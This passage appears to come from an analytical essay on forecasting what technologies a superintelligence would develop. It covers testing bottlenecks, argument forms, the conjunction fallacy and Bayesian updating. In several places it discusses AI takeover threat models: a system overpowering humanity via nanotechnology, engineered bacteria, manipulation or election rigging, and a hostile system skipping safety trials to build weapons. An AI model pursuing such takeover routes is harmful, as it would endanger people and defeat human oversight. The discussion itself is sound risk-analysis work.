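The early output of a superintelligence should lean towards fields where testing is quick. Suppose there are two ways to keep food fresh. A new preservative would take people one year to design and nine years to test for safety. A far better refrigerator would take 13.5 years to design and 1.5 to test. Human engineers would finish the preservative first, in 10 years, compared with 15 for the refrigerator. If thinking were 100 times faster, the preservative would still take about 9 years, but the refrigerator would take about 20 months. The refrigerator would then come first, and we could predict that change without knowing how either one works.

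This calculation assumes that the experiments take as long as before. If better thinking also makes the experimental part *k* times shorter, the speed-up becomes

1 / (*p*/*s* + (1 − *p*)/*k*).

Much of the dispute is about *k*. For a biology project that is 10% thinking, with *s* = 100, a tenfold speed-up requires *k* to be about 9. Kelly's argument implies a much smaller value, at least for living things, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a large one. Part of Amodei's factor of ten comes instead from running many projects at once, which increases the number of discoveries per year but doesn't make any particular cure arrive sooner.

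### Where AI has been fast and slow

Evidence from 2026 fits the prediction. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A program takes seconds to test. The year's most famous AI result was in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof.

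Biology looks different because finding out what an enzyme does in a living cell takes laboratory work. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 AI agents, working mostly on their own, had searched a huge database of DNA and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Such a search is nearly all computation, and the company's experts don't know what the system does, as Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*.

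Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, shows that testing a drug can take much longer than designing it. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. It had a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months, and even that work included making and testing molecules in a laboratory. The drug was still in human trials in 2025. Lung scarring gets worse over months and years, so doctors have to wait to see whether treated patients do better. If regulators approved the drug in 2030, to pick a date for illustration, the whole project would have taken ten or eleven years. Had AI produced the molecule instantly, the project would have gone at most about 1.2 times as fast.

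When AI speeds up thinking of ideas more than testing them, untested ideas pile up. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten ideas a month and test all ten, but with AI it thinks of fifteen and tests eleven. After a year it will have 48 untested ideas. If most of the extra ideas are bad, though, the backlog doesn't slow progress much.

AI's lead in software and mathematics may also be due to practice. Developers train AI systems by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding success, which is easiest where a computer can mark the answer. This explanation and the faster results in these subjects both depend on work being easy to test. A superintelligence would by definition be good at biology as well, so the gap due to practice would mostly close, but cells would still take as long to grow.

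Regulation also slows medicine. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and warns that a flood of AI-designed candidates would "jam or overload" it. Only developers who follow the rules face this delay. A hostile system could skip the trials, and if it were building a weapon, it would not need to test for safety. Dangerous technologies might therefore arrive before the medicines that need the same knowledge.

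### Simulations and robotic laboratories

Amodei suggests that regulators could let simulations replace some of the tests used to predict whether a drug is poisonous and to choose its dose. Suppose ten of every hundred candidate drugs would succeed in human trials, and a simulation correctly classifies 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. It would pass nine good drugs and nine bad ones. If only these enter trials, each success takes an average of two trials instead of ten, though each trial still takes as long as before.

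Better drugs would also be easier to test. The number of patients needed in each half of a trial is roughly

16 / *e*²,

where *e* is the drug's average benefit divided by the usual spread between patients. A weak drug with *e* = 0.2 needs 400 patients in each half, but one with *e* = 0.8 needs only 25. This is a good reason to think that intelligence can shorten experiments indirectly. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months.

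Machines can also run the experiments. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a robotic laboratory that makes quantum dots, tiny crystals used in displays. Earlier systems measured each reaction only after it finished. The new one continuously changes the mixture as it flows through a tube and takes a reading every half second, which yields at least ten times as much data. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for a robotic laboratory to run, with the aim of making a protein outside living cells. The cost of making the protein fell by 40%.

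Both results are gains in *k*, but the researchers chose problems that suit a robot. Quantum dots form in seconds or minutes, and making proteins outside cells avoids the wait for cells to grow. Robots can also collect misleading data quickly. In 2023, researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the results concluded that the laboratory had misread its X-ray measurements and had discovered no new materials.

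*Levers for Biological Progress*, Asimov Press' reply to Amodei, argues that his forecast requires much faster experiments and better data, and Anthropic seems to agree. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the company's new laboratory in September. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had announced a programme to discover drugs for neglected diseases, but R&D World noted that it didn't say what it would do with any promising candidates.

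Small machines generally work faster than large ones, so experiments on molecular machinery could be quick once someone had the instruments. Technologies meant to last or to travel far are the hardest to speed up. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but concedes that nobody could be sure in that time whether it had worked.

Space probes would also be slow to test. Epoch AI quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects superhuman AI agents to develop, within a year or two, spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Even at that speed, a probe would take more than four years to reach the nearest star, and its first report from there would take another four to come back. A system that didn't wait for that report would have to launch a design it had never fully tested. It would then have good reason to rely on well-understood physics and leave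 wide margins for error, as Drexler did on paper. Where tests are slow, a superintelligence's first machines may therefore look more like the conservative designs that people have already published.

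## When is an inference from intelligence to a technology valid?

In philosophy, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. People can make almost any argument from intelligence to a technology valid by adding premises, so the argument's strength depends on which premises they have to add and how likely those are. For example, a superintelligence might give its first space probes wide safety margins, but only if it wanted probes and couldn't test them quickly, and we can't infer either condition from its intelligence alone.

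### Five forms of argument

Most arguments of this kind take one of five forms, or combine several of them.

| Argument from | What it must assume | The most it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lower bound | Some option is feasible, within reach in time and valuable to the system, and the system is competent | A result at least as good, by the system's own standards |
| Physical limits | We have the limit right, the system keeps gaining as it gets closer, and some route leads there | Performance near the limit |
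| Means that serve most goals | The system's actual goals are among them, and are large enough to justify the cost | A broad function, such as collecting energy |
| Past behaviour of capable systems | The new system shares whatever caused the behaviour, and the known cases are typical | A tendency |
| A detailed story | Every step works | One possible route |

Anyone who predicts a technology from physical limits assumes that a system keeps gaining as it approaches those limits, and this assumption is easy to overlook. Physics allows solar panels that turn more than 80% of sunlight into electricity. Suppose an 80% efficient panel costs five times as much per square metre as a 25% efficient one. It yields only 3.2 times the power, so a builder with plenty of land would choose the cheaper panel, whereas someone arguing from the limit would predict the more efficient one.

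An argument from past behaviour depends on knowing what caused that behaviour. Thompson's evolved circuit relied on the quirks of one chip because he tested every candidate on that chip. A more capable designer would produce equally fragile machines only if its tests were similarly narrow.

Combining two forms of inference can support a stronger conclusion than either supports alone. Dyson's prediction of an infrared glow around other stars required both the premise that energy is useful for many different goals and the physics of waste heat.

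### "It would build nanotechnology"

Suppose someone argues that a superintelligence would build molecular nanotechnology because Drexler's designs obey known physics and the system could make them work. If both premises are true and the machines would serve the system's goals, it would achieve at least as much as the machines would allow. To conclude that it would build them, we also need the missing premise that it would find nothing it liked better, whether among the softer technologies that Jones preferred or among methods that nobody has described.

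Other kinds of argument also don't establish that greater intelligence would lead to a particular technology. Physical limits suggest that a system seeking the strongest possible materials would control where the atoms go, but it might do so by growing crystals. Nearly any large project would benefit from better manufacturing, whatever the method. Past AI systems have often met specifications in ways nobody expected, which is a reason to doubt any forecast of a particular technology.

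The missing premise can make a large difference. Someone might be 65% sure that nanotechnology sets a minimum, but think that if it does, it has only a one-in-three chance of beating every alternative. That person should put the probability that the system builds nanotechnology at about 22%.

The premise is easier to defend for a narrow task. If a system needed a gear made of 3,000 atoms, each in an exact position, most current manufacturing methods would be useless and few competing methods would remain. A forecast about how the system would make that gear would be much narrower than one about manufacturing in general, but better supported.

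### "It would build something unlike anything we imagine"

The claim that a superintelligence would develop unfamiliar technology is almost certainly true if read literally, as meaning that at least one of its technologies would be unfamiliar. People usually mean that its technology as a whole would be unfamiliar, which is much less likely. Suppose it develops ten technologies, for energy, transport, medicine and so on, and each has an 80% chance of being unlike anything people have proposed. If the chances are independent, at least one is practically certain to be unfamiliar, but the chance that all ten are is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

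The stronger claim requires every recorded proposal to be worse than some alternative. A superintelligence's ability to think of more options doesn't guarantee this, because its options would still include ours. The argument also needs the premise that each field has a better option that is achievable and very different from anything people have described. Someone could establish this for a field by showing that all known proposals fall far short of what physics allows and that none of them can be improved. If a proposal is already close to a physical limit, any better one could be only slightly better.

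Other forms of argument give this claim mixed support. AlphaGo Zero moved away from human corner sequences, but it also rediscovered much of human Go. Strict physical requirements, such as those on an eye that has to see sharply, tend to rule out designs, which makes the remaining ones easier to guess. A detailed story gives no support, because people can't describe a machine they can't imagine.

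### Why detailed stories persuade

Nobody can make a claim more probable by adding details to it. The conjunction rule states that for any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. Consider a story in which a system designs some proteins, gets a laboratory to make them, has them assemble into a simple machine, uses that machine to build harder ones, and gets those to copy themselves. If each step has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have, the whole story has a probability of

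0.8⁵ = 33%.

For the whole story to be 80% likely, each step would have to be about 96% likely.

People often judge such stories as if details made them more likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters rated the more detailed scenario more than three times as likely as the general one, even though it is only one of the ways the general one could happen.

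A similar question about oil had a smaller effect. Forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, but they gave a price rise together with such a fall a 0.36% chance. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people slip into judging how likely an outcome would be if its cause had already occurred. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applies their result to futurists, whose detailed accounts of the future can seem convincing for the same reason.

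No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself, because each group saw only one version. A commenter on an account of the experiment argued that the people who read about Poland had in effect learned a plausible way for relations to break down. On this reading, the other group's mistake was failing to imagine one. We can't tell from the experiment whether 0.47% was too high or 0.14% too low, and both could be wrong. Someone who hears a vivid story about nanorobots may therefore overrate its likelihood, while someone who hears only that a superintelligence could overpower us may underrate the danger because no method comes to mind.

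People make this error less often when they are asked for numbers of cases instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the narrower group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% did so, as did 11% of students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster could imagine 100 futures with a superintelligence, count those in which it makes goods very cheap, and then count how many of those involve assemblers.

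The forum post *For FAI* makes the complaint from the point of view of someone who works with materials. The writer found superhuman AI much easier to believe in than molecular nanotechnology, and thought that linking them made the warning about AI less credible. A very capable system could instead take power by manipulating people or rigging elections. One reader replied that nanotechnology was only one of a dozen examples, so at least one was likely to work.

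Both could be right, because they were judging different claims. "It will take power with nanotechnology" is less probable than "it will take power", but "it could take power, for instance with nanotechnology" adds no requirement. An agent can also change its plan when a step fails. If the system in the five-step story had an independent backup for every step, also with an 80% chance of working, each step would succeed 96% of the time and the system would reach the end 82% of the time, though the story exactly as told would still have a probability of only 33%.

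### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Both claims depend on options that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, writing about scientific theories in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), called such options unconceived alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes how physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. At each stage, the evidence they already had also supported a later theory that they hadn't thought of. Stanford found the same pattern in many fields and concluded that today's best theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

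Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, had argued that we needn't suspend belief in a theory until someone produces a serious rival. In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), Samuel Ruhmkorff denies that history gives us evidence of such rivals in any particular field, because a general record of oversights doesn't show which field has the next one. Ruhmkorff also thinks that scientists may eventually gather evidence that no plausible rivals remain in a field.

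Rowbottom (2016), in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, applies the idea to methods, instruments and experiments, which brings it closer to technology. When physicists replaced Newton's mechanics, they learned that it was not exactly true, but the bridges engineers had designed with it still stood. Likewise, a machine no one has conceived can make an assembler obsolete without making it impossible. Unconceived alternatives therefore weaken forecasts of what a superintelligence will build much more than they weaken claims about what it could build.

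For the same reason, Kitcher's reply is less useful to a forecaster than to a scientist. A scientist has to decide what to believe now, and can wait for a rival to appear. A forecaster has to predict what a superintelligence will choose to build, and its options may include rivals that only it can think of.

### Giving "something else" a probability

We can complete the list by adding "something else", which statisticians call the catch-all, and giving it a probability, but we still can't say how likely a particular result would be if it were true. In an exchange reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2017), the statistician George Barnard asked Leonard Savage, who had recommended the catch-all, what chance a penny has of landing heads if "something else" is true. Nobody can say, because "something else" includes both two-headed and two-tailed pennies.

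*Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives* (Jellema, 2022) examines the same problem in criminal trials. A court may have to decide whether a defendant is guilty when there is an innocent explanation that nobody has thought of. To use Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the court would need to know how likely the catch-all (the hypothesis that some such explanation is true) was beforehand, and how likely the evidence would be if it were true. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called the problem of estimating the second probability "utterly intractable".

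Even a sensible starting figure for the catch-all causes trouble later, because the probability of each new proposal normally has to come out of it. Suppose a forecaster gives "something else" 50%, and each new proposal takes half of what remains. The first gets 25%, the second 12.5% and the fifth less than 2%, even if the fifth looks just as good as the first. Starting with a much higher figure leaves room for new proposals, but it makes every existing proposal improbable however good it is.

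Jellema thinks we can often judge whether plausible alternatives exist without knowing what they would be. The signs include how thorough and open-minded the search was, how well the known explanations fit, how good the available evidence is and how complicated the case is. In one of Jellema's examples, a lazy detective can safely assume she has missed nothing in a robbery case, because the suspect has confessed and a camera filmed the crime. A diligent detective who has worked much harder can't assume the same about a murder with conflicting witnesses and many leads.

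A forecaster should leave much more room for unforeseen designs in atomically precise manufacturing than in pedal-powered vehicles. Very few laboratories have worked on atomically precise manufacturing, Drexler only sketched many parts of his proposed factories, and the number of possible molecules is enormous. People have been building and racing different layouts of pedal-powered vehicles for more than a century, and a new layout is cheap to test.

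Barnard's question is also easier to answer about a competent agent than about a penny. If the system could have built assemblers but chose something else, it presumably expected the alternative to serve its goals at least as well. So someone who knows that it wanted cheap goods can be fairly confident that it would produce them under the catch-all too, even without knowing the method. This inference requires knowing the system's goal, and it doesn't show how likely the catch-all is.

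### "What, magic?"

If people always assign some probability to unknown methods, they can use them to protect any claim from criticism. In an online discussion of AI risk, a sceptic complained that ruling out nanotechnology seemed to change nothing, because others would answer that the AI might use something nobody had thought of, which the sceptic compared to magic. The same reasoning would let someone who believed in dangerous aliens explain away every failure to find them.

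An opponent replied that the two cases differ because people who fear AI can point to progress in building it, while the possibility of an unknown weapon gives no reason to expect aliens to arrive. The unknown method, the opponent argued, only explains how a much more intelligent AI would win. The main reason to expect it to win is what happened to chimpanzees when a more intelligent species appeared.

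The opponent also conceded that if someone examined a range of proposed methods and showed that greater intelligence helped with none of them, this would be evidence against the danger. But intelligence does seem to help with hacking, designing diseases and designing weapons. This reply answers the charge that nothing could count against the claim. It is less successful at showing how large an advantage intelligence gives, since the comparison with chimpanzees is only one case, and people's advantage over them also comes from language and from knowledge that builds up over generations.

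A prediction that a superintelligence will achieve something can reasonably appeal to methods we haven't thought of if nothing rules out the result and there is independent evidence that the system could achieve it. Known physics rules out sending a message to a star four light years away and getting an answer within a week, whatever the method. But a cure for a disease could be among the drugs that haven't been made yet, since chemists have made only a tiny fraction of the possible ones and no known law implies that all the others would fail.

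### When a named mechanism fails

Readers of the 2023 review that called mechanosynthesis research more or less dead had a related dispute. Several said this made little difference to the danger from AI, since engineered bacteria could do the same harm. One reader objected to this change of argument by imagining that Alice warns ten times that a ship's boilers will explode, then says the ship will hit a sandbar instead when an engineer explains that the boilers are fine. The reader wrote that Alice may be right, but that we should now be a little less worried.

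Another reader answered that the original fear was of a saboteur on board, and that tampering with the boilers was only one example of what he might do. Learning that the boilers were safe would not measurably change this reader's estimate of the chance that the ship would sink. The objector replied that if people had chosen the ten clearest ways to sink the ship and all ten had failed, everyone should be less worried, so even one failure must reduce the worry somewhat.

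A calculation can show how much. Let T be the claim that powerful technologies are within a superintelligence's reach, and start with a probability of 50%. Let *a* be the chance that the named mechanism works if T is true, and *b* the chance that it works if T is false. (It could work even then, for example if assemblers turned out to be possible but too slow to matter.) If the mechanism fails, Bayes's theorem gives

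P(T) = (1 − *a*) / ((1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)).

| Chance the mechanism works if T is true | If T is false | P(T) after it fails | P(T) after it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 36% | 83% |
| 10% | 5% | 49% | 67% |

If a mechanism was more likely to work if T is true, its failure must lower the probability of T, as the objector says. But the other reader can be right that the drop is small, because the failure of a long shot barely changes the probability. These small drops add up. If ten long shots fail independently, each with a 10% chance of working if T is true and a 5% chance if T is false, the probability of T falls from 50% to 37%, about as far as when one leading candidate fails.

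The two sides still disagree about how likely the mechanism was to work, which they can settle partly by checking what people said before it failed. Nobody can consistently present a mechanism as strong evidence that powerful technologies are within reach and then treat its failure as irrelevant. But if someone said from the start that the mechanism was only an illustration and would probably fail, its failure does little to weaken their argument.

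The effect of showing that a mechanism is impossible also depends on its role in the argument. In a lower-bound argument, a named machine shows that the goal is achievable, so if the machine is impossible, the argument fails and a new one is needed with another machine. The saboteur argument relies instead on a general belief about what clever people can do. One reader compared it to chess. If a club player lists ten moves with which a grandmaster might win, and the moves turn out to lose, the grandmaster is still the favourite. But the grandmaster is the favourite because of a record of past games, and a superintelligence has no such record.

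Changing the mechanism can be reasonable. Gershman (2019) argues that people can rationally keep a central belief after a failed prediction by revising a supporting assumption, if they had strong reasons for the central belief and the new assumption makes the failure unsurprising. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, Neptune, which they found in 1846. They later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist. Both proposals were reasonable, but only telescope observations could show whether they were true. Replacing diamond nanorobots with engineered bacteria is also reasonable, but the claim about bacteria needs its own evidence.

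For now, the calculation is mostly hypothetical, because nobody has shown that assemblers are impossible.

### What would change the odds

Some observations would affect one form of argument and leave the others alone.

| Argument from | Stronger if | Weaker if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lower bound | Someone builds a working part of the named machine, or finds a second machine that avoids its most doubtful step | The machine needs a step that nobody can make reliable, or would take decades to develop |
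| Physical limits | Builders keep paying for the last few percent of performance | Mature technologies level off far below the limit because further gains cost too much |
| Means that serve most goals | AI systems with unrelated goals seek the same resources without instructions to do so | Systems with open-ended goals stop once they have enough |
| Past behaviour | One system's designs change in a consistent direction as it gets more capable, while its goal and tests stay the same | The pattern disappears when researchers change the training or the tests |
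| A detailed story | Experimenters carry out its steps one by one | A step fails and has no substitute |

Engineers could also measure how often an AI system's best design uses an approach they hadn't thought of. Before giving the system a problem, they would each list every approach they could think of. Afterwards, judges who hadn't seen the lists would describe how the system's best design works, and others would check whether that approach was on a list. If it was missing from the lists in eight problems out of 20, the best estimate for "something else" would be 40%, though with so few problems the true figure could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A superintelligence would probably go beyond the lists more often than today's systems do. Repeating the test with each new generation of AI would show whether the share was rising, and how fast.
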